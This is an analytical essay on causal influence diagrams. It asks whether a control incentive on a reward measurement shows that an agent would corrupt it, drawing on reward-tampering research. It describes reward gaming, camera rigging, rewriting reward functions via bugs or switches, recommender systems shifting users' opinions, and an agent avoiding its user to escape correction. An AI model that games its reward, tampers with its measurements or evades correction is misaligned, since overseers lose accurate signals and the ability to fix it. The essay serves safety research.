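# Does a Control Incentive on a Measurement Show That an AI Agent Would Corrupt It?

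## Targets, measurements and causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that shows what an agent decides, what the decision affects and what the agent earns reward for. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent would have a reason to influence. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is a cleanliness score that a program computes from the robot's camera. The robot can raise the score by cleaning the floor or by taping a picture of a spotless floor over part of the lens. Both actions increase the reward through the score, so there is what the literature calls an instrumental control incentive on the score. Roughly, this means that the robot's choice matters to its reward through its effect on the score. The robot's owner cares a great deal which of the two it does, but finding the incentive may not show which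 it would choose.

### The parts of a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. Decision nodes (squares) represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes (diamonds) represent the numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. Chance nodes (circles) represent all other variables, such as the state of the floor, the state of the lens and the score.

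An arrow into a chance node or a utility node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a small example in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. A state S1 and an action A1 together determine the next state S2, which determines a reward R2, and an information link from S1 to A1 shows that the agent knows its starting state. One variable can influence another only if a directed path, a route that follows the arrows forwards such as A1 → S2 → R2, leads from the first to the second. No directed path runs from A1 to S1, so the agent can respond to S1 (for the robot, how dirty the floor was this morning) but cannot change it.

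The graph specifies only the structure. Predicting behaviour from it also requires a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, given the values of the nodes that point to it. That distribution may ignore one of those nodes, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out. Leaving out an arrow from the robot's decision to the lens is therefore a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out an effect that the arrow would only allow for.

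Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1980s to help people make better decisions, and the causal interpretation of their arrows comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. In papers published between 2019 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and several universities combined the two to predict what a system trained on a given objective would do. Researchers still use this framework. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends it to a more general class of models for economics, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses it to formalise the problem of getting honest answers from an AI system that may know more than its developers.

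### Why a reward is a measurement

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts to maximize its reward, which is a number that some process computes. The designer wants something other than the number, such as a clean house. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a house-cleaning robot. Cleanliness is hard to quantify objectively, so the robot's training has to rely on an assessment by a program or a person. Programs can have bugs, and human supervisors can make mistakes or be tricked.

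Friedl and colleagues express the same constraint with the arrows in a causal influence diagram. In their example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences those measurements, but nobody records it. The developers can reward a correct answer about temperature by checking it against the report, but they have no record of sunshine to check an answer against. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility node because training feedback cannot be a direct function of something the developers do not observe, even if they care about it.

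The target outcome is what the designer wants to improve, and the reading is the value the reward depends on. The measurement mechanism is whatever turns the state of the world into a reading, such as a camera plus scoring code for the robot, or a test suite for a program that writes software. It can also be a person. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a human rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. The measurement error is the gap between the reading and the target outcome, and it can occur even if the agent doesn't misbehave. In the weather example, the anemometer at one station jams and shows "no wind" from then on, but the AI system didn't cause the jam.

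The same distinction applies to rewards. The observed reward is what the reward process actually computes and the agent receives. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designer had in mind. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the two are the same. The 2021 tampering paper drops this assumption and defines two functions of the same state, an implemented reward function and an intended one. The 2017 paper instead uses a true reward and a "corruption function" that turns the true reward into the observed one in each state. In its example, a house robot gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in states where the sensor works.

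If any corruption function is possible, an agent can learn nothing about the true rewards from the observed rewards alone. Everitt and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and 1. For any environment, they construct a second one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and they change the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent receives the same data in both environments and so behaves the same way in both, but its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst policy. If the robot leaves the shower and bakes cakes for reward, it cannot rule out from its data that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

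The authors say that the result is not surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The result also concerns an agent that learns from rewards, and a designer with a diagram may know much more than such an agent. But a designer who has only a log of high scores is in the same position as the robot. The designer has to know or assume something about how the reading depends on the target outcome, and a causal influence diagram is one way to write down such assumptions.

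### Hacking, gaming and tampering

The vocabulary for what can go wrong comes largely from the same researchers. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter use "reward hacking" for cases where an agent seems to have found a better strategy but has actually found a loophole in how the reward is specified. They distinguish two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it. The standard example is an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to get a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it lost every race. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle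 use it to rewrite the score.

The 2021 paper further divides tampering by what the agent interferes with: the implemented reward function, as in the Mario case, or the information that goes into that function. Its hypothetical example of the second kind is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) still uses this split, treating a falsified report and a hidden observation as cases of tampering with the input.

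In the paper's loose definition, though, both kinds of tampering mean "inappropriately" influencing something, and the definition depends heavily on that adverb. A robot that cleans the floor also changes the input to its reward function, since the camera now delivers a different picture, but that change is intended. Requiring the agent to leave the relation between the world and the picture alone doesn't solve the problem, because, as Everitt and colleagues note in the tampering paper, this relation changes whenever an agent turns its head, which nobody minds. Under their more careful definition, the agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relation beyond its "intended range of variation". This is sensible, but the range comes from the designer's intentions, and a plain causal arrow from the agent's action to the camera does not specify it.

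The paper is also slightly inconsistent about the line between gaming and tampering. Its introduction excludes gaming from tampering, but a later discussion classes input tampering as a type of gaming, in which the agent feeds doctored information to an intact reward function. The taped-over lens would then count as both. The inconsistency matters little because the two words mainly sort cases by where the agent intervened, whereas a robot's owner mostly needs to know whether the score still carries any information about the floor.

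Corruption is an agent's influence on a reading that makes it a worse guide to the target outcome, and repair is influence that makes it a better one. The 2017 paper uses "corruption" more broadly, for any departure of observed from true reward, including faults that the agent did not cause. Under the narrower definition used here, a jammed anemometer is a case of corruption only if the agent jammed it, and is otherwise just an error.

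### A running example

The robot's situation fits in a graph of five nodes. D is the robot's decision. T is the target outcome, how clean the floor really is on a scale from 0 to 10. E is the measurement error, M is the reading, and U is the utility. The decision affects both T and E, the reading is their sum, and the reward is simply the reading:

M = T + E and U = M.

Two directed paths lead from the decision to the utility. D → T → M → U runs through the floor, and D → E → M → U runs through the error. Everitt and colleagues draw much the same contrast for a toy grid of rocks and diamonds in their DeepMind post. They use one colour for the paths by which they want the agent to get reward and another for the paths that represent tampering.

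The numbers in this example are invented. The lens starts out smudged, which makes the score two points too low, and the robot can take one of four actions.

| Decision (D) | Target outcome (T) | Measurement error (E) | Reading and utility (M = U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Clean the floor | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Wipe the lens | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tape a picture over part of the lens | 3 | +6 | 9 |

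A robot that maximises U tapes the picture, because that gives a reading of 9, while cleaning the floor gives 6. Taping the picture is corruption, because the floor stays as dirty as before and the reading's error grows from two points to six. Cleaning the floor is purely an improvement, because it raises the reading by five points without changing the error. Wiping the lens is harder to classify, because it raises the reading by two points entirely through E and leaves the floor as dirty as before, but it is a repair, since it makes the reading exactly right.

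(The size of the error is a crude yardstick for how good a guide the reading is. A camera that always reads two points low still ranks floors correctly, and anybody who knows about the smudge can add the two points back. With one number per option, size will do.)

If the robot has no picture to tape, its best option is to clean the floor, since 6 is more than 3, and the owner gets the clean floor she wanted. The graph stays the same, including the arrow from D to E, because wiping the lens still affects E.

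A reliable marker of corruption would have to flag every agent whose best choice corrupts the reading, and no agent whose best choice only improves the target outcome. In the example, it would flag the robot with the picture but not the robot without it. Flagging every agent would meet the first requirement, and flagging none would meet the second, but a control incentive would have to meet both to serve as the marker.

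## What the control-incentive rule computes

The control incentive grew out of an older idea, the value of control. The value of control of a variable X is the highest expected utility the agent could reach if it could set X in addition to making its own decision, minus the highest it can reach through its decision alone. This value is defined whether or not the agent has any means of affecting X. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on X when this value is greater than zero.

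### Things an agent would like to control but can't

Their example is a machine learning system that recommends a calorie intake and whose utility is the user's fitness. The system receives a step count from a fitness tracker and a walking distance that a program estimates from the step count alone. Control over fitness would help the system, as would control over the user's physical activity, which affects fitness, and over the tracker's firmware, because a more accurate step count would allow better recommendations. "Setting X" therefore includes changing how X responds to its causes, since freezing the step count at 10,000 would only make the count useless. Control over the estimated distance would not help, because the system already has the step count it is based on.

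The rule first deletes from the graph the information links that an optimal decision doesn't need, such as the one from the estimated distance. A variable can have a positive value of control only if a directed path still leads from it to a utility node.

However, the system can't influence most of the variables that pass this test. In the diagram, the recommendation affects only fitness, so the system can't make the user exercise or update the firmware. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, using a chess program as an example. Under the 2019 definition, the program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it can't bring that about. They conclude that the definition overstates the incentives that shape what an agent does.

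The 2019 paper had already noted this problem, pointing out that people may wish for weaker gravity but can do nothing about it. But it also gives a reason to care about the longer list. A diagram is only an approximation, and an agent may find a route that the designer left out, as with the Super Mario bug. Value of control is still useful here. According to *incentives from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, it picks out the variables the agent would like to influence if it could. A designer who trusts the diagram needs a shorter list of variables that the agent can affect and whose values make a difference to its reward.

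### Changing one variable and holding the rest fixed

Everitt and colleagues based their 2021 definition of the instrumental control incentive on a thought experiment. If the agent could choose its decision's effect on X separately from the decision's other effects, "would that choice matter?"

Carey and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects test results through attendance, and may also affect them directly, for instance because students can rewatch the hard parts. The calculation isolates the effect through attendance by supposing that the lecture is not online but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture were online. The test result in this mixed situation is a "nested" counterfactual because the answer to one hypothetical question (what would attendance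 have been?) is an input to another (what would the results have been with that attendance?).

Nobody can observe the mixed situation, so we have to compute it from a model that holds chance events fixed. Carey and colleagues therefore put all the randomness into background variables and make every other variable a deterministic function of its causes. For example, if half the class would have had flu that week with the lecture in the hall, half the class also has flu in the mixed situation.

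In symbols, write X(d) for the value that X would take under decision d. Write U[X(d)] for the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U[X(d)]] ≠ E[U].

Both expectations assume that the agent follows the optimal policy and are conditional on what it observes before deciding. The version in Carey and colleagues makes explicit that one alternative decision, in one situation that has some chance of arising, is enough for a control incentive.

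Statisticians who study mediation call the difference between the two sides a natural indirect effect. They use it to measure, for instance, how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks goes through blood pressure. A control incentive on X therefore means that, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision would have a nonzero indirect effect on the agent's utility through X.

The definition uses "not equal" rather than "less than", so a gain in utility counts as a control incentive just as a loss does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's utility is its cleanliness score minus the units of battery charge it uses. A quick clean scores 6 and uses 1 unit, for a utility of 5. A deep clean scores 8 and uses 5 units, for a utility of 3, so the quick clean is best. If the robot did the quick clean but the score alone took its deep-clean value, utility would be 8 − 1 = 7. Since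 7 is not equal to 5, there is a control incentive on the score.

The inequality also doesn't involve what the designer wants. It tests whether X makes a difference to the agent's utility, and that difference can be good, bad or neutral for everyone else. It doesn't detect harm that has no effect on the agent's utility. If the robot's brush scratches the floor and scratches don't affect the score, there is no control incentive on scratches, even deep ones. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), which restates and extends this work, defines a separate "impact incentive" to cover such side effects.

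### The path rule

Computing a nested counterfactual takes numbers as well as a graph. The attraction of the theory is that part of the answer can come from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U.

In this theorem, a graph "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers consistent with the graph produces it.

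The first half of the theorem is called soundness. If no such path exists, no set of numbers gives a control incentive on X. This is because either no directed path leads from D to X, so X(d) is the same for every d, or none leads from X to U, so changing X has no effect on utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The second half, completeness, is the claim that if the path exists, then some set of numbers gives a control incentive. In the proof's construction, every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The agent's choice is therefore copied along the path to the utility node, so utility equals the choice and the best choice is 1. If X is then given the value it would have had under the choice 0, that 0 is copied along the rest of the path and utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is a control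 incentive on X.

"Complete" means that any stricter rule based on the graph alone would miss cases in which an incentive exists. A path in the graph still doesn't guarantee an incentive in a particular system, because the proof uses numbers chosen to make the incentive appear, and the numbers in a real system may be different.

Suppose the robot's camera is dead and the score stays at 0 whatever happens. The designer's diagram still has arrows from the floor to the score and from the score to the reward, so under the path rule the graph admits a control incentive on the score. But the incentive does not exist here, because the score is the same under every decision. Carey therefore describes the graphical criteria as ways of ruling incentives out. If the diagram is correct, a missing path shows that there is no incentive, but showing that an incentive exists requires numbers as well as a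 path.

### When the reading carries all of the agent's influence

The full definition, with numbers, might still distinguish an honest robot from a dishonest one. In the running example, both paths from the decision D to the utility U pass through the reading M. This is common, because whenever an agent's reward depends on a score and on nothing else the agent can affect, every path from its decision to its reward runs through the score.

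It also makes the nested counterfactual very simple. Write U(d) for the utility the robot would get by actually choosing d. Suppose the robot takes its best action but the reading takes the value it would have had under d. The decision has no way of affecting utility except through the reading, so once the reading has its value under d, so does the utility:

U[M(d)] = U(d).

Substituting this into the definition shows that there is a control incentive on M if, for some alternative d, the expected value of U(d) differs from the best action's expected utility. No action has a higher expected utility than the best one, so the value for d must be lower. If several policies are optimal, they all have the same expected utility, so it doesn't matter which one is used for the comparison. There is therefore a control incentive on M exactly when, in some situation that can arise, some available option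 is worse than the best one.

That condition is about the robot's options, and we learn very little about M from it. It holds for nearly any task worth training an agent on, since an agent whose options all earned the same reward would have nothing to learn. The derivation also works for any other variable on every path from the decision to utility, including the utility node itself.

The flag gives little information, as another invented example shows. The robot starts with a clean lens and a score of zero. Idling gives T = 0 and E = 0, working gives T = 3 and E = 0, rigging the camera gives T = 0 and E = 5, and working thoroughly gives T = 5 and E = 0. The table compares three robots with different options.

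| Options | Best option | Utility of best option | Utility if M took its value under another option | Control incentive on M | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, work | Work | 3 | 0 (idle) | Yes | 3 |
| Idle, work, rig | Rig | 5 | 0 (idle), 3 (work) | Yes | 0 |
| Idle, work, work thoroughly | Work thoroughly | 5 | 0 (idle), 3 (work) | Yes | 5 |

The first robot cleans the floor because that is its only way to raise the score. The second can rig the camera, so it does that and leaves the floor dirty. The rule flags the reading in both cases, so a flag does not show that a robot would corrupt the reading.

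Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not measure the relative strength of incentives. Measuring the size of the difference, as well as whether one exists, would not distinguish the second robot from the third, though it would be useful for other purposes. Both robots have readings of 0, 3 and 5 and a best option that earns 5, and every quantity that enters the definition for M is identical, yet one leaves the floor filthy and the other leaves it spotless. Any refinement that uses only the readings and the utilities must therefore give the same answer for both. Separating them requires knowing how each reading divides into target outcome and error.

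The flag can also be absent when corruption is possible. Suppose a robot can only clean the floor, for a reading of 3, or rig the camera in a cruder way that also gives 3. Its choice doesn't affect its reward, so there is no control incentive on M, but rigging is one of its two optimal choices. This happens only when all the options give the same reward. If the robot can also idle, the flag returns, though the robot is still indifferent between cleaning and rigging.

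Value of control does no better on these cases, although it gives different numbers. If the score can go up to 10, free control over M would be worth 7 to the first robot and 5 to the second and third. It would be worth nothing to a robot that could already push the score to 10 by taping up a good enough picture. That robot has the most power over its score but no value of control on it, while the control incentive remains. The Alignment Forum post describes control incentives as a refinement of value of control to variables that the agent is both able and willing to control. This is true of graphs, since a path from D through X to U includes a path from X to U, but not of every set of numbers, because value of control measures what additional power would be worth and a control incentive concerns power the agent already has.

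*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for causal influence diagrams, and Carey compares it with the control incentive. People distinguish between someone who means to deceive and someone who means to do a job, but under this definition both the second and third robots intend to influence the reading. Roughly, an agent intends to influence a variable if some inferior policy would become at least as good once the variable was guaranteed to take the value it has under the agent's actual policy. If the second robot is guaranteed a reading of 5, idling becomes as good as rigging, so it intended the reading. If the third robot is guaranteed a reading of 5, idling becomes as good as thorough work, so it intended the reading too. Intention and the control incentive can differ in other cases, partly because intention depends on what the agent believes, but they share the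 same path rule and give the same result on a reading that carries all of the agent's influence.

### Clicks and opinions

The literature's standard example of an undesirable control incentive is a system that chooses which posts to show a social media user, with the number of clicks as its utility. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Carey and colleagues share the AI researcher Stuart Russell's worry that such a system will change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. For example, a more emotional user might be more predictable.

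The diagram has separate nodes for the user's original opinions and the influenced opinions that result from seeing the posts. Under the path rule, the system has a control incentive on two variables, the influenced opinions and the clicks. It has none on the original opinions, because the user held them before the system chose anything.

The result for M explains the flag on clicks. Clicks are the utility, so every path from the choice of posts to the utility ends at clicks. The graph therefore admits a control incentive on them, and the incentive exists whenever some selection of posts would earn fewer clicks than the best selection. The 2019 paper notes that an agent trivially wants to influence X when X is a utility node, and that this was already known.

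The flag on opinions can be more informative, because only part of the system's influence on clicks passes through opinions. Carey describes the relevant nested counterfactual as the number of clicks if the user had the opinions they would have arrived at after seeing apolitical posts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, the system's best selection is a set of polarising posts that earns 10 clicks, and the same posts would earn 7 from a user with those calmer opinions. The difference of 3 is what the system gains from the change in the user's opinions, separately from how attractive the posts were, which is useful to a designer worried about manipulation.

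But the calculation would give the same numbers if the posts were about gardening and had turned the user into a keen gardener who clicks on gardening articles. Carey allows elsewhere in the thesis that users may discover new interests and that this may be desirable, provided it does not result from manipulation by the system. The calculation does not distinguish a new interest in gardening from political polarisation, because it measures only how many clicks the change adds, which is 3 in both cases.

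Everitt and colleagues object only to the incentive on influenced opinions. Their proposed redesign removes that incentive but keeps one on a predicted version of the clicks, since a system with no incentive to seek clicks of any kind would have no reason to show people posts they like. Influenced opinions and clicks both pass the same path test in the original diagram. Everitt and colleagues treat them differently because they think a recommender should respond to people's opinions without trying to change them, and no node or arrow in the diagram represents that judgement.

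## Giving the measurement mechanism its own node

We learn little from a control incentive on a score because the score depends on both the state of the world and the mechanism that measures it. The best defense of the analysis is that a designer can examine the two separately. The designer draws one node for the floor and another for the camera, then checks whether the robot's choice affects its reward through the floor, the camera or both. Researchers have used causal influence diagrams this way to study reward tampering, and this work is probably the strongest case for applying the method to measurements.

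### A node for the reward function

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The next state depends only on the current state and that action, and a fixed function turns each state into a reward. Every path from an action to a reward therefore runs through a state, as in A1 → S2 → R2, and the agent cannot alter the function.

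*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this assumption may fail because a physical system computes the reward, and that system is part of the world and can change. *REALab* (2020), which presents a DeepMind platform for tampering experiments, similarly objects to the usual assumption that feedback is secure. An agent in the same world as its human supervisor or its reward code may be able to corrupt either.

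In their tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues therefore give the implemented reward function its own node at every step. Write F2 for the function in force at step 2. The reward R2 now depends on both the state S2 and the function F2, so there are two kinds of path from the agent's action to its reward:

A1 → S2 → R2 and A1 → F2 → R2.

The agent can earn reward through S2, by changing the world (for example, by delivering a package), or through F2, by changing what counts as success. Everitt and colleagues want it to use only the path through S2, because users care about the state of the world and rarely about the reward function itself. The model also contains the intended reward function, which stays the same throughout.

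Different kinds of tampering use the path through F2. In a 1950s experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat. The paper also imagines an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The paper claims only that a standard agent "may" have a reason to tamper. Tampering gains nothing if, for instance, the implemented function already gives every state the maximum reward.

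The extra node makes a missing path much more informative. If a designer can truthfully omit every path from the agent's actions to the reward function, then by the path rule the agent has no incentive to change that function, though it still has a reason to change the state. The same argument doesn't help with the reward as a whole, because an agent whose actions can't affect its reward has no reason to do anything.

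### A node for the camera

Tampering with the reward function's input needs a different node. Reward functions usually work from an observation, such as a camera image, and not from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues add a variable for the relation between the task-relevant features of the state and the observation. Write L2 (for "lens") for this relation at step 2, and O2 for the observation. The path for input tampering is then

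A1 → L2 → O2 → R2.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks. The agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves, though a fifth fake would clear its view again. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area, which doesn't require moving a real diamond.

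The diagram also shows a drawback of this strategy. If the agent and the reward function share one camera, the agent needs the picture to choose its next action, so a path O2 → A2 → R3 gives it a reason to keep the picture informative. For example, a robot with a covered lens may bump into furniture. If the reward function has its own camera, this drawback disappears and the overall incentive to tamper is stronger, a difference that a diagram with a single node for the score would not show.

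Separating the function from its input is also useful in practice. An implemented reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so anyone with access to it can check what reward it would give for any input. The relation between the floor and the camera image takes the whole state of the world and is much harder to query. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes input tampering as basing rewards on "inaccurate state information", but the path through L2 carries any change to the relation, including one that makes the information more accurate.

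### The robot's two paths

In the running example, the target outcome T and the measurement error E already have separate nodes, and utility is always T + E. We can therefore test each node on the robots from the previous section. To test E, we keep the robot's best action but change E alone to the value it would have had under another action. We test T the same way.

For the robot that can idle, work or rig the camera, rigging is the best option, with T = 0, E = 5 and a utility of 5. If E alone took the value it has under working, utility would be 0 + 0 = 0 instead of 5, so there is a control incentive on the error. If T alone took the value it has under working, utility would be 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 5, so there is also a control incentive on the target outcome. The floor meets the definition even though this robot does no cleaning, because a robot with a rigged camera would score even higher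 if the floor were also clean.

The table adds a fourth robot, again with invented numbers. This robot can idle, rig the camera or scrub the floor, and scrubbing gives T = 8 and E = 0.

| Options | Best option | Utility | Utility if T alone changed | Utility if E alone changed | Incentive on T | Incentive on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, work | Work | 3 | 0 (idle) | 3 (idle) | Yes | No |
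| Idle, work, work thoroughly | Work thoroughly | 5 | 0 (idle), 3 (work) | 5 (idle), 5 (work) | Yes | No |
| Idle, work, rig | Rig | 5 | 5 (idle), 8 (work) | 0 (idle), 0 (work) | Yes | Yes |
| Idle, rig, scrub | Scrub | 8 | 0 (idle), 0 (rig) | 8 (idle), 13 (rig) | Yes | Yes |

The extra node helps distinguish the robot that works thoroughly from the robot that rigs its camera. The two were identical in every quantity used in the test on the reading, but only the rigging robot has an incentive on E.

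But the robot that scrubs the floor has the same two flags as the robot that rigs the camera, even though it leaves the floor at 8 and the rigging robot leaves it at 0. The definition flags E for the scrubbing robot because its utility would be 13 with both a rigged camera and a scrubbed floor, though none of its options provides both. Since utility here is a simple sum, there is a control incentive on E exactly when some available option gives a different error from the best option. A flag on E therefore shows that the robot could have changed the error by choosing differently, but doesn't show that its best choice makes the error worse.

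A defender could reply that the test should count only losses. The rigging robot loses 5 points if E returns to the value it has when the robot idles, and it never loses anything through T. The scrubbing robot loses 8 points through T and nothing through E. Counting only losses therefore distinguishes the two robots. It is also close to the tampering paper's informal description of an instrumental goal, which requires the event that the agent causes to increase its reward.

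The stricter test, however, requires the values of T and E under each option, and a designer who has those values already knows how clean each option leaves the floor. The test also doesn't distinguish repair from corruption. Suppose the robot with the smudged lens can only do nothing, for a reading of 1, or wipe the lens, for a reading of 3. Although wiping is a repair, the robot's whole gain from it comes through E, as the rigging robot's gain does.

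### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues work through tampering with the reward function in another version of the grid. The agent moves objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. There are one diamond and two rocks. At each step the agent receives

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

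Two weights, each either +1 or −1, make up the implemented reward function F. Each weight has a switch tile on the grid and flips when the agent stands on that tile. When the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets both weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The weights start out reversed, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

The next table shows the reward per step once the agent has finished moving things. An empty goal area always gives 0, and leaving out one of the two rocks gives a value between those in the table.

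| State of the weights | Diamond only in the goal area | Both rocks only | All three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start (diamond −1, rock +1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| After a visit to the user (diamond +1, rock −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both weights at +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the episode is long enough to make the walking worthwhile, the best the agent can do is a reward of 3 per step. Everitt and colleagues report that an optimal standard agent sets both weights to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. From the starting position, it only has to flip the diamond switch to set the weights this way. The row for the corrected weights also gives the intended reward for each arrangement. The arrangement that gives the agent 3 has an intended reward of −1, while pushing in only the diamond would have had an intended reward of 1.

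An agent can have an incentive to tamper even without the user tile. DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of small test environments, includes a version with three rocks, no user tile and weights that are correct at the start. An agent that flips the rock switch and gets all four objects into the goal area earns a reward of 4 per step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone, while a hidden score for the intended task is −2. In a similar environment, where the agent pushes around a word that determines which objects earn reward, Everitt and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned that tampering increased its reward.

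To compute the control incentive for the version with the user, we can treat the agent as choosing one complete plan. The formal definition covers a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues allow that decision to be the choice of a whole policy. The best plan yields a utility of 3 per step. Changing only the weights to their values after a visit to the user would lower this to −1, so there is a control incentive on F. Changing only the contents of the goal area to those under a plan that delivers only the diamond would lower utility from 3 to 1, so there is a control incentive on the state too. Utility therefore depends on both paths, as the diagram suggested.

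An agent can also earn reward through the state without doing what the user wants. Suppose the grid contained no switches and no user, and the weights kept their starting values. The agent would push both rocks into the goal area for a reward of 2 per step, though the result is worth −2 to the user. All of that reward would come through the path that the researchers want the agent to use. This is reward gaming, like the boat that circles in the lagoon, and the tampering paper sets it aside as the separate problem of specifying a good reward function. An agent with no incentive on F may still do badly if F is wrong.

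### Tampering by leaving the function alone

The arrow from the agent's action to the reward function, A1 → F2, covers both the switches and the agent's walking to the user, who then corrects the weights. Everitt and colleagues state that changes to the function in their model include both the agent's influence and the user's updates. The same arrow therefore represents an agent rewriting its objective and an agent accepting a correction.

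Suppose somebody fences off the switches, so the agent can affect the weights only by visiting the user. Its best plan is now to avoid the user and collect both rocks for 2 per step, because after a correction it could get only 1, for the diamond. The user would certainly object to this plan, although the agent tampers only by leaving the weights of its reward function as they were. If the weights alone took their corrected values, the two rocks would give −2, so there is a control incentive on F.

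Swapping the numbers of objects gives a fenced grid with two diamonds and one rock. The agent can get 1 per step for the rock without a correction, or 2 for the diamonds with a correction, so its best plan is to go to the user, accept the correction and do the intended task. If the weights kept their starting values and nothing else changed, the two diamonds would give −2. Utility would fall from 2 to −2, as in the first grid, so there is again a control incentive on F of the same size.

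| Objects in the fenced grid | Best plan | Utility | Utility if F alone changed | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond, two rocks | Avoid the user, collect the rocks | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Two diamonds, one rock | Visit the user, collect the diamonds | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Counting only losses doesn't distinguish the two agents, because both lose 4 points. The agent depends on the error staying in place in one grid and on the user removing it in the other. A visit to the user can also be what the designer wants, as when an agent seeks better evidence about the intended reward.

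Adding a node for "the agent visits the user" would separate the user's corrections from the switches, but it wouldn't distinguish these two agents, because each agent's reward depends on whether the visit happens. To distinguish them, the diagram would need to represent which outcome of the visit the designer wants.

### Intended conditions and an intended range

The tampering paper supplies this information separately. Everitt and colleagues suppose that the user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that the implemented reward function will then eventually match the intended one. These conditions usually require the agent to leave the source code and the training feedback alone. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by violating one of the conditions. Formally, the conditions are a list of permitted state-action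 pairs.

In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the switches. They give the right result for both fenced grids, because the agent that avoids the user breaks a condition and the agent that visits the user breaks none. But the arrow and the size of the incentive are the same in both cases, so only the list of conditions distinguishes them.

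The paper acknowledges that tampering with the reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", because its definition depends on the intended conditions and on treating a part of the environment as the implemented reward function. In a standard MDP, the position of a switch is part of the state, just like the position of a rock. An agent that steps on a switch moves the world to a state where it earns a higher reward, which is what reinforcement learning trains agents to do. The extra node records the modeller's decision to treat the switches differently from the rocks, and the intended conditions specify which changes to the switches are acceptable.

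The list also sorts actions by whether they are permitted, which is slightly different from sorting them by their effect on the reading. At the start both weights are wrong, so an agent that stepped once on each switch would set diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1, as the user intended. This would make the reward an accurate guide to the task, but it would still count as tampering under the paper's definition because the agent stepped on the switches. A reward-maximising agent has no reason to do this, since it gets more reward with both weights at +1. A designer may well want to forbid such repairs anyway, because an agent that edits its own reward function whenever it thinks the function is wrong is hard to supervise.

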